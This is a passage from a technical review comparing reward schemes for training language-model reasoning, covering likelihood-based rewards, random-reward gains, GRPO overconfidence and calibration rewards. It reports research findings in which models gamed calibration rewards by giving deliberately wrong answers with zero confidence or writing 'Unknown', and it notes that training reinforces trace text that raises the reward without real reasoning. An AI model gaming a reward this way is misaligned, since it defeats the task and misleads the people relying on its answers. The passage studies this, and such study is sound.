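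RLPR's lead over the binary reward is larger on Llama, at 4.1 points, but part of it may come from the training setup, which put the binary reward at a disadvantage. On Qwen, training with the binary reward skipped questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. On Llama and Gemma, this filter would have removed over 90% of the questions, so Yu and colleagues turned it off and made only one update per batch instead of four. RLPR kept its own filter, which drops questions whose rewards barely vary across the eight responses. But the binary reward's filter would have removed that many questions only because the reward rarely gave these models anything to learn from.

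The other two comparisons in the table are less direct. The trained-verifier score belongs to General Reasoner, another group's system, so it also reflects differences in data and training. VeriFree's developers had published results only for Qwen3 models, so its score comes from a rerun by Yu and colleagues. They used the official code and VeriFree's own prompt, which worked better than theirs. In a separate test on a 3-billion-parameter model, however, VeriFree's accuracy dropped by 8 points with that same prompt, while RLPR's stayed stable under all three prompts tried.

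Yu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of RLPR one at a time. Accuracy on TheoremQA fell from 55.4 to 52.7 when they stopped subtracting the no-reasoning baseline, and to 52.5 when they removed the filter. Replacing the token average with the likelihood of the whole answer cut it to 33.5, below the untrained model's 41.4. The same replacement cut the score on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, from 56.5 to 34.2, below the untrained model's 37.6.

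This is strong evidence against using the likelihood of the whole answer on RLPR's data, which includes long answers. It is weaker evidence for short answers, since VeriFree uses that likelihood and reached 47.6 on TheoremQA in the rerun. It is also unclear whether the token average beats the geometric mean. The paper's formula for the alternative is a geometric mean, but the paper explains the failure by saying that changing one token's probability from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ cuts the reward tenfold, which is true only of the plain product.

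In one comparison, changing the training questions raised the Minerva score more than changing the reward did. With a rule-based reward, switching from mathematics questions to WebInstruct raised the score from 50.6 to 54.9. Switching to RLPR's reward on the same questions added another 1.6 points. Adding RLPR's reward to a rule-based one on mathematics questions raised the TheoremQA score from 44.8 to 48.8, but the Minerva score fell from 50.0 to 49.0.

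### VeriFree on short answers

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions, all with gold answers of fewer than seven tokens. They mainly compared the results with those from the same kind of training using a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier.

| Benchmark | Model size | Untrained | Trained verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
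| MMLU-Pro | 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| GPQA | 1.7B | 17.7 | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| GPQA | 4B | 24.7 | 44.4 | 42.4 |
| GPQA | 8B | 38.9 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Minerva | 1.7B | 19.5 | 30.5 | 21.0 |
| Minerva | 4B | 29.4 | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| Minerva | 8B | 38.2 | 39.0 | 30.5 |

On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree roughly matches training with a verifier at every model size, even though it doesn't use one. On GPQA, it does worse than training with a verifier for the two smaller models. On Minerva, the two larger models score lower after VeriFree training than before it. The main reason to use this kind of reward is to train models to give free-form answers in subjects without a verifier, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA don't test this because both are multiple-choice.

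The drop on Minerva may be partly due to how the answers were graded. Zhou and colleagues, who graded with a rule-based program, report a Minerva score of 23.5 for General Reasoner. Yu and colleagues, who graded with language models, report 51.7 for the same system, although the two papers' sampling settings also differed. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that papers report the grader along with the result.

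Zhou and colleagues also found that the average gold-answer likelihood and MMLU-Pro accuracy rose together during training of the 8-billion-parameter model, with a correlation of 0.82. They conclude that the likelihood is a good proxy for reasoning ability. But any two quantities that improve over a training run will be correlated, so this doesn't show that one causes the other.

### Correct answers in different words

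In one of Zhou and colleagues' training questions, the model had to name the type of object astronomers use the period-luminosity relation for. It answered "Cepheid variables", and the gold answer was "cepheid variable stars". Any reader would accept the model's answer, but the reward counts only the exact gold wording, including the lower-case "c".

If every trace for a question leads to the same alternative wording, the penalty is about equal for all of them, and the baseline removes most of it. The problem is worse when the wording varies between traces, as in the earlier example of 8/5 and 1.6, where the better trace got the lower reward.

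Zhou and colleagues collected several equivalent correct answers for each question in a mathematics dataset and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on them. This worked only slightly better than training on a single gold answer per question. Correct answers vary much more in law and medicine than in mathematics, so relying on a single gold answer could reduce performance more in those fields.

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score the answer that the model actually produced. The intuition is that two wordings of the same answer tend to be likely after the same traces. For a produced answer $y_i$, their reward (CER) averages the probability of the gold answer over all the sampled traces $z_j$, giving more weight to traces after which $y_i$ was also likely:

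$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, z_j)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, z_j)}$$

Their example is the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the gold answer "No". Suppose the model writes three traces and gives a different answer after each (the numbers here are invented).

| Produced answer | Probability of "No" | Probability of "It is not" | Probability of "Yes" | Probability reward | CER |
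|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| "It is not" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

An exact-match verifier would reward only the first answer. The probability reward gives the paraphrase a quarter of what "No" gets, and CER gives it 40%, so CER reduces the penalty for different wording but doesn't remove it. CER also gives partial credit to wrong answers. On a counting problem in the paper, the wrong answer, 13, received 0.313, and the correct answer, 14, received 0.752.

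Xiao and colleagues prove that the average CER equals the model's success rate under exact matching. Training on the full gradient of that average would therefore be the same as training on exact matches. Instead, they treat each reward as a fixed number during the update, which allows a paraphrase to be reinforced.

They trained two Qwen3 models on 50,000 general questions and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks.

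| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| Rule-based verifier | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| VeriFree (rerun) | 44.9 | 48.4 |
| Trained verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 |
| Rules and CER combined | 49.0 | 52.5 |

CER beats exact matching by about 2 to 3 points, as expected if wording matters, but it beats the trained verifier by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. With 16 traces per question, training the smaller model took 67.4 hours with CER and 57.5 hours with the trained verifier. Using four traces cut CER's training time to 55.6 hours and still gave an average score of 48.0. When the training questions were mathematical, CER did about as well as the rule-based verifier.

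VeriFree's low scores here come from a rerun by Xiao and colleagues. In theory, its reward has the same average as exact matching, yet it scored lower than exact matching on the general questions and 4 to 5 points higher when they trained on mathematics. Differences of that size between rewards with the same objective suggest that implementation matters as much as the choice of reward, so a rival's rerun is weak evidence against a method.

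### Credit for individual reasoning tokens

All of these rewards give one score to a whole trace. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, start from the log-probability reward and adjust it token by token. They compare how likely each reasoning token is when the model can see the gold answer in its prompt with how likely it was for the original model without the answer. Tokens that become relatively more likely get more credit:

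$$\hat A_{j,t} = \hat A_j + \lambda\,|\hat A_j|\,\omega_{j,t}$$

Here $\hat A_j$ is the advantage of trace $j$, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and $\omega_{j,t}$ is the adjustment for token $t$, which is limited to between −1 and 1. A token's credit therefore differs from its trace's by at most 10% and always has the same sign.

This study is most useful for its comparison of rewards on the same data. Piao and Park trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 21,204 questions and did not try to reproduce any rival system in full.

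| Training | Mathematics and science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.76 | 31.21 |
| Binary reward | 31.48 | 34.56 |
| Log-probability reward | 31.49 | 36.37 |
| GeneralThinker | 33.97 | 37.04 |

The log-probability reward matches the binary reward on mathematics and science and beats it by 1.8 points on general knowledge. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in their ranking test.

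The evidence for a further gain from adjusting individual tokens is weaker. The gain on mathematics and science is 2.48 points, and more than half of it comes from one competition test, AMC23, where the score rose from 20% to 30%, a difference of four questions out of 40. The result also depends heavily on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was 0.05, 0.2 or 0.4, the general-knowledge average was between 33.96 and 34.96, lower than with no token adjustment. Piao and Park acknowledge that the adjustment may respond to formatting or to cues that reveal the answer, rather than to sound reasoning.

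### Gains from random rewards

Higher scores after training are not enough to show that a reward identifies good reasoning, which casts doubt on many of these improvements. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

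Researchers disagree about why random rewards can work. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability and can amplify tendencies the model already has, such as working through a problem in computer code. The share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90% in training with uninformative rewards, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasizes that random rewards with clipping mainly change how certain the model is, much as entropy minimization does.

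A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards still helped, but random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains.

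Doubts about the starting scores also make the reported gains less certain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training, and they include *Spurious Rewards* among the papers whose baselines they question. The baselines in the studies above are uncertain too. Without further training, Qwen3-8B scores 59.8 on MMLU-Pro in Zhou and colleagues' tests and 51.9 in Xiao and colleagues'. This 7.9-point gap is larger than the 7.4 points that VeriFree's training added.

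None of the four methods was tested against a random reward, which matters most for RLPR's results on mathematics. RLPR training without any mathematics questions raised Qwen2.5-7B from 63.0 to 78.0 on MATH-500, and the binary reward raised it to 76.5. Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 50.1 to 54.1 with RLPR, and to 51.9 with the binary reward. Much of Qwen's improvement may therefore have come from the model's existing habits or knowledge of the test.

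Comparisons between rewards on the same model and data are less vulnerable to this problem, because a benefit from training on any reward at all should raise both scores. The ranking test avoids it because it involved no training. Results on Qwen3 may still be affected, since these models come from the same developer and may share some of the same tendencies.

The best evidence from other model families is that Yu and colleagues' RLPR improved a Llama model by 6.4 points and a Gemma model by 6.1, averaged over seven benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama models gained little or got worse in Shao and colleagues' random-reward experiments, so the effect of random rewards is unlikely to explain a gain this large. That explanation remains possible, however, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can help any model that can already produce useful behavior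 from the prompt, and its tests include Llama-3.1-8B.

On Llama, RLPR also beat the binary reward on all seven benchmarks, with margins from 0.5 points on GPQA to 8.3 points on the held-out WebInstruct questions. On Gemma, it beat the binary reward on only four. Tests on models other than Qwen remain rare. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

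## What each reward teaches a model to do with doubt

Two models can prefer the same answers, and so have the same accuracy, while giving the alternatives very different probabilities. That difference matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to decide when to trust the model. In theory, the probability reward pushes a model toward certainty, while the log-probability reward pushes it toward the actual odds that each answer is right.

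### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a forecast of how likely an event is. Suppose the event's true probability is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$. The rule is proper if reporting $q = p$ gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The two most common rules are the logarithmic score and the Brier score. Here $a$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and higher scores are better:

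$$S_{\log}(q, a) = a\log q + (1-a)\log(1-q), \qquad S_{\text{Brier}}(q, a) = -(q-a)^2$$

Unlike expected calibration error (ECE), both rules also reward telling likely events from unlikely ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses both rules to compare ways of estimating whether an answer is correct.

Now consider a set of questions that look alike to a model. The gold answer is A for 60% of them and B for the other 40%. The model gives A the probability $p$ and B the probability $1-p$ every time. Its average probability reward is

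$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

The average probability reward, $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$, keeps rising until $p = 1$, where the model is certain of A and wrong on 40% of the questions. The average log-probability reward is $0.6\log p + 0.4\log(1-p)$. Its derivative, $0.6/p - 0.4/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.6$, so this reward is highest when the model's probability for A matches how often A is right.

| Probability of A | Average probability reward | Average log-probability reward |
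|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | −0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.520 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.580 | −0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.598 | −1.85 |
| 1 | 0.600 | −∞ |

The binary reward has the same optimum as the probability reward, because the two have the same average under exact matching. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that expected accuracy is a linear function of the probabilities of all possible responses, so it reaches its maximum when one correct response has all the probability. If several responses are correct, any split of the probability among them scores equally well, although the paper presents putting it all on one response as the only kind of optimum.

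The probability reward is only one term away from a proper score. Writing out the Brier score over all possible answers $a$ to a question with gold answer $y^*$ gives

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(\pi(a) - \mathbb{1}\{a = y^*\}\big)^2 = \pi(y^*) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \pi(a)^2 - \frac{1}{2}$$

The first term on the right is the probability reward, and the second is a penalty for concentrating probability on a few answers. With the penalty, the optimum in the 60/40 example is again $p = 0.6$. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for sampled answers. If each sampled answer's reward is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it, the average update is half the gradient of the Brier score.

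The token-average reward isn't proper either. For a one-token answer it equals the probability reward. For longer answers it is linear in the probability of each token, so it is highest when the model always picks the most common next token, even if this can lead to an answer that is less often right. Suppose the gold answer is "New York" for 30% of similar questions, "New Orleans" for 30% and "Los Angeles" for 40%, with each word being one token. The token average is highest when the model always starts with "New", the first word of 60% of the gold answers, but whichever city it then names is right 30% of the time. The probability reward is highest when the model always answers "Los Angeles", which is right 40% of the time, and the log-probability reward is highest when the model gives the three answers probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%.

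Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length also shifts the optimum if the possible answers differ in length. In the 60/40 example, if A has one token and B has three, B's term in the expected reward is divided by three and the best $p$ becomes 0.82.

Even the log-probability reward preserves doubt only about questions that the model can't tell apart. A model that has memorized the gold answer to every training question scores best by giving each of those answers a probability of 1. Guo and colleagues' image classifiers became overconfident this way, even though they were trained with a proper scoring rule.

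### Results on short mathematical answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested these rewards on two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained each model on two sets of short-answer problems, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). The model wrote 32 traces for each question, and the baseline for each trace was the mean reward of the other 31. Their binary reward gave 100 points for an exact match, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

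Greedy success is the success rate when the model takes the most probable token at every step, and sampled success is the rate when it draws each token at random according to its probability. Each cell below gives greedy success, then sampled success, as percentages averaged over two training runs.

| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
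| None | 17.1 / 10.8 | 21.2 / 16.6 | 10.1 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 11.0 |
| Supervised, no trace | 14.4 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 12.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 6.5 |
| Binary | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Probability | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
| Token average | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |
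| Log-probability per token | 43.7 / 34.8 | 56.1 / 42.5 | 32.2 / 18.3 | 38.1 / 25.8 |

The choice of reward hardly affects greedy success. The likelihood rewards beat the binary reward by 0.3 to 3.9 points in the first three settings and are within a point of it in the fourth. This small lead is not robust, since with four traces per question instead of 32, the binary reward scored 42.1 for Llama on MATH and the log-probability reward scored 40.6.

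Sampled success, however, is higher with the binary reward. For Llama on MATH, it is 41.4 with the binary reward and 34.7 with the log-probability reward, and the gap is wider in the other three settings.

Hedging can cause this without any loss of knowledge. In the 60/40 example, a model that is certain of A is right 60% of the time whether it decodes greedily or samples. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 is also right 60% of the time when it decodes greedily, but only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time when it samples, because it sometimes picks the less likely answer.

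Sampling loses more accuracy relative to greedy decoding as the number of alternatives grows. If one answer has a probability of 0.4 and twelve others have 0.05 each, and these probabilities match how often each answer is right, greedy decoding is right 40% of the time and sampling only 19%. This could be why the drop is so large on the harder DeepScaleR problems.

A model trained on log-probability reward therefore needs greedy decoding, at least for the final answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues believe sampling is also why Tang and colleagues got weak results on MATH with the single-trace version of this reward.

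### Doubt within a trace and between traces

The rewards differ most in perplexity. The table gives the perplexity of the gold answer after a single trace and after averaging the answer's probability over 32 traces. The 32-trace figures are converted from the average log-probabilities that Kwiatkowski and colleagues report.

| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
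|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 / – | 8.9 / – | 137.3 / – | 13.1 / – |
| Supervised, no trace | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Binary | 13.9 / – | 8.3 / – | 16.9 / 7.5 | 34.9 / 10.8 |
| Probability | 7.1 / 3.7 | 5.9 / 2.8 | 10.3 / 5.1 | 15.3 / 5.4 |
| Token average | 3.0 / 2.2 | 2.0 / 1.5 | 3.7 / 2.3 | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Log-probability | 2.2 / 2.0 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 2.3 / 2.2 | 1.8 / 1.8 |
| Log-probability per token | 2.3 / 2.0 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 2.3 / 2.2 | 2.0 / 1.8 |

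Binary and log-probability training give Llama nearly the same greedy success on MATH, but perplexity is 13.9 with binary training and 2.2 with log-probability training. In the last column, binary training raises greedy success from 14.0% to 38.3% but worsens perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference to how the rewards treat wrong answers. Only the log-probability reward heavily penalizes making an improbable gold answer even less probable, which strongly encourages keeping some probability on plausible alternatives.

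The gap between the two figures in a cell indicates whether a model is unsure after every trace or confident after each one, but in different answers. Suppose that, on the 60/40 questions, a model ends 60% of its traces 99% sure of A and the rest 99% sure of B. Averaged over many traces, its probability for A is about 0.6, and its perplexity is 2.0. After a single trace, it is often almost certain of the wrong answer, and its perplexity is 9.2. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 after every trace has a perplexity of 2.0 with one trace or many.

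Log-probability training produces the second kind of model. Its perplexity barely changes between one trace and 32, so its traces mostly agree on how likely the gold answer is. With the probability reward, perplexity changes much more, so the traces disagree more, and averaging over them makes the model less overconfident. But even with 32 traces, these models have higher perplexity than the supervised model, which writes no trace and answers far fewer questions correctly. So on some questions, almost every trace must lead the model away from the gold answer.

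With 32 traces, the token-average reward gives a perplexity close to the log-probability reward's, although in theory its optimum is as extreme as the probability reward's. The perplexities may be close because the token average's answer term still trains the likely tokens in a gold answer that is improbable as a whole, whereas the probability reward multiplies every token's update by the tiny probability of the whole answer.

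JEPO provides a further test because it rewards a group of traces together, so the model can be confident in different answers after different traces. Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran it with four traces per question. Compared with the single-trace log-probability reward under the same conditions, JEPO gave higher perplexity after one trace in all four settings and nearly the same perplexity over 32 traces. Its sampled success was 3.5 to 6.2 points higher. A model trained with JEPO therefore has about as much doubt overall, but more of it appears as differences between traces and less as uncertainty within each trace.

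This distinction matters to users because a single run of a JEPO-trained or probability-trained model gives an answer with high confidence. They have to run the model many times to find out how often its answer changes.

### How GRPO creates overconfidence

A proper reward can still produce an overconfident model, because the training algorithm transforms the rewards before using them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traced overconfidence to this division.

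The first test used simulated yes-or-no questions from 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model chose a probability of "yes" between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category, and its reward was the log-likelihood of the observed answer. With GRPO, the model's probability moved to 0.99 for categories where the true rate was above one half and to 0.01 where it was below. In the second test, Qwen3-4B reasoned about whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell, then wrote a probability and received a reward based on real experiments.

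| Algorithm | ECE, simulated | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO (mean of the others as baseline) | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO (learned baseline) | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy is almost the same in every row, so someone who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

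An example shows how the division causes it. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and the model estimates it at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in three attempts. All three estimates are scored against the same outcome. If the event happens, their log rewards are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it doesn't, they are far apart, with a standard deviation of 0.45, because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes severely. Dividing by the standard deviation puts both cases on the same scale, which removes most of that penalty.

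| Stated probability | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.002 | −0.78 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0.023 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.021 | 0.70 |

Training favors the correct value, 0.8, without the division, but strongly favors 0.9 with it. As the model states higher values, the difference between the two standard deviations grows, which pushes the stated values up further.

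Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend the analysis to any number of outcomes. If outcome $k$ has a true probability of $q_k$, and the model's rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma_k$ when $k$ occurs, then for large groups the division shifts the target from $q_k$ to

$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/(\sigma_k + \epsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j + \epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the standard deviations in the example, a true probability of 0.8 becomes a target of about 0.95. When there are more than two outcomes, the shift can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

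Ye and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model they trained to forecast news events. Dividing by the standard deviation worsened both the Brier and logarithmic scores, whichever of the two was the reward, but did not significantly change accuracy. It mainly hurt calibration, making the forecasts too extreme. This is one of the few results on confidence from a model with well over 8 billion parameters.

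The argument should carry over to gold-answer rewards, since all the traces for a question are scored against the same gold answer. JEPO and Native Reasoning Training divide by the group's standard deviation. VeriFree doesn't. Kwiatkowski and colleagues don't either, so the low perplexities they got with the log-probability reward come from training without this distortion.

### Rewarding stated confidence

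Another approach leaves the answer's token probabilities alone and trains the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence $q$. The reward adds the Brier score to the binary reward. With $a = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

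$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

If the answer has probability $s$ of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting $q = s$, which gives $s - s(1-s) = s^2$. This rises with $s$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that many questions had no certain answer. They also tested the trained models on six other datasets.

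| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Binary, with a prompt to analyze uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Binary, plus a second model that predicts correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, without the written analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

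RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a similar mathematics experiment, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged. Most of the improvement comes from the reward, since prompting the model trained with a binary reward to analyze its uncertainty helped little. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, which is still high.

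Binary training pushes models toward certainty, but it lowered ECE on HotpotQA because it raised accuracy by 23 points, closer to the model's already excessive confidence. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse. Ma and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a binary reward, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on a mathematics competition, and average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

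The logarithmic score can't simply replace the Brier score in RLCR. With it, a model that has probability $s$ of being right and reports that probability honestly earns an expected reward of $s + s\log s + (1-s)\log(1-s)$, which is negative whenever $s$ is between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns about 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

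Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a range of rewards, without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the first three datasets, it covers questions of medium difficulty.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed | HotpotQA |
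|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 65.7 |
| Log score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + log score | 69.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 64.7 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier score | 75.2 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 65.1 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log score | 74.3 | 40.6 | 42.0 | 65.4 |
| Correctness + Brier score (RLCR) | 74.8 | 38.0 | 41.8 | 65.0 |

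A reward for calibration alone destroys accuracy, because the model can get a perfect score by answering every question wrongly with zero confidence. Some models learned to write "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. If the reward combines correctness with a doubled Brier term, the model scores better by giving up when its chance of success is below 50%. With the logarithmic score, that threshold is about 65%. As expected from these thresholds, both combinations do the most damage on datasets where the model is usually wrong. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic score to 0.19 lowers its threshold to about 1.3%, and accuracy recovers.

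Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that avoid this problem but penalize errors in one direction more heavily. The Brier score treats both directions alike. If the true chance of success is 0.7, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 compared with stating 0.7. One of the new rewards gives $c$ for a correct answer with confidence $c$, and $c + \log(1-c)$ for a wrong one. With this reward, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. When used to train Qwen and Gemma models, the rewards mostly produced the expected order from most to least overconfident, with the correctness-only reward at the overconfident end. But the reward with the heaviest penalty for overconfidence reduced accuracy on DeepMath to 22.6%.

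Researchers disagree on how much RLCR reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that when a model is overconfident, updates that raise accuracy also raise confidence, and so worsen calibration. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and each reward updates only the corresponding tokens. On five mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy was 4.3% higher than RLCR's, and it reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. RLCR reduced accuracy less in the other two studies, by at most about two points.

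Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper score, since it uses the absolute difference between confidence and a measure of accuracy. If that measure were the correctness of one answer, the 60/40 problem would return, because the expected difference at confidence $q$ would be $0.6(1-q) + 0.4q$, which is smallest at $q = 1$. DCPO reduces this problem by also comparing confidence with the share of correct answers in the group.

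A single confidence score leaves out the alternatives. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B to list several answers with a confidence for each, and scores each confidence with a Brier score. In the 60/40 example, the ideal output is A with 0.6 and B with 0.4. On a medical dataset, the trained model's lists of three diagnoses contained 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from an RLCR model, but the accuracy of the top diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%.

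### Measured and inferred calibration

Nobody appears to have published the calibration error of a model's answer probabilities after training the model to produce reasoning traces that raise the likelihood of the gold answer. The argument that the log-probability reward preserves doubt better than the probability reward rests on theory and on the perplexities Kwiatkowski and colleagues reported.

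Perplexity alone can't be used to tell whether a model is calibrated, because it also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, one model gives its choice a probability of 80% and is right 80% of the time. Another gives its choice 99.3% and is right 90% of the time. Both give the correct answer an average log-probability of −0.50, so they have the same perplexity, but only the first is calibrated.

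Perplexity also depends on wording. Supervised training without a trace reduced Llama's perplexity on MATH from 67.3 to 2.6, but its greedy success fell from 17.1% to 14.4%, so the model probably learned mostly how the dataset's answers are worded. Differences in knowledge or wording are less likely to explain the contrast between the binary and log-probability rewards, since both led to similar rates of exact matches under greedy decoding. The most natural explanation is that the binary-trained models are overconfident, but the log-trained models could be well calibrated or too cautious, and perplexity doesn't distinguish the two.

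The two closest measurements each differ from this case in one respect. Bereket and Leskovec used a log-likelihood reward and measured ECE, but for probabilities that the model wrote down. Damani and colleagues measured the token probabilities of the model's own answers, but after training with a binary reward. They found an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 63%, so average confidence was close to 99%. They explain that the model usually commits to an answer in its reasoning, which makes the answer's tokens almost certain. The probability of an answer after a reasoning trace therefore largely reflects whether the answer follows from the trace, and is a poor measure of whether the trace is right.

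*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained models on the correct option with both the logarithmic and Brier scores, but without written reasoning. On about 10,000 test questions, more than half of them from unfamiliar sources, models that read the question once had an ECE of 0.069 to 0.137. A proper score in training therefore doesn't guarantee calibration on new questions. The paper's main model runs its layers repeatedly before answering. Between the third and eighth pass, its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.0%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.082 to 0.093, because its confidence kept growing after most answers had stopped changing.

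## Whether the written reasoning does any of the work

When a reward is based on the probability of the gold answer, the reasoning trace affects the reward only by changing that probability. Training therefore reinforces any text that raises the probability, whether or not the text contains reasoning. This gives reason to doubt the third premise in the case for these rewards, that a likely gold answer remains a sign of good reasoning under optimization.

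### Four kinds of trace

The table uses the question "Pens cost $2 for three. How much do 12 pens cost?", whose gold answer is "8". For each of four kinds of trace, it gives an invented example and invented probabilities of "8" with and without the trace.

| Kind of trace | Text | Probability without the trace | Probability with the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | "12 pens are four packs of three, and 4 × 2 = 8." | 0.30 | 0.97 |
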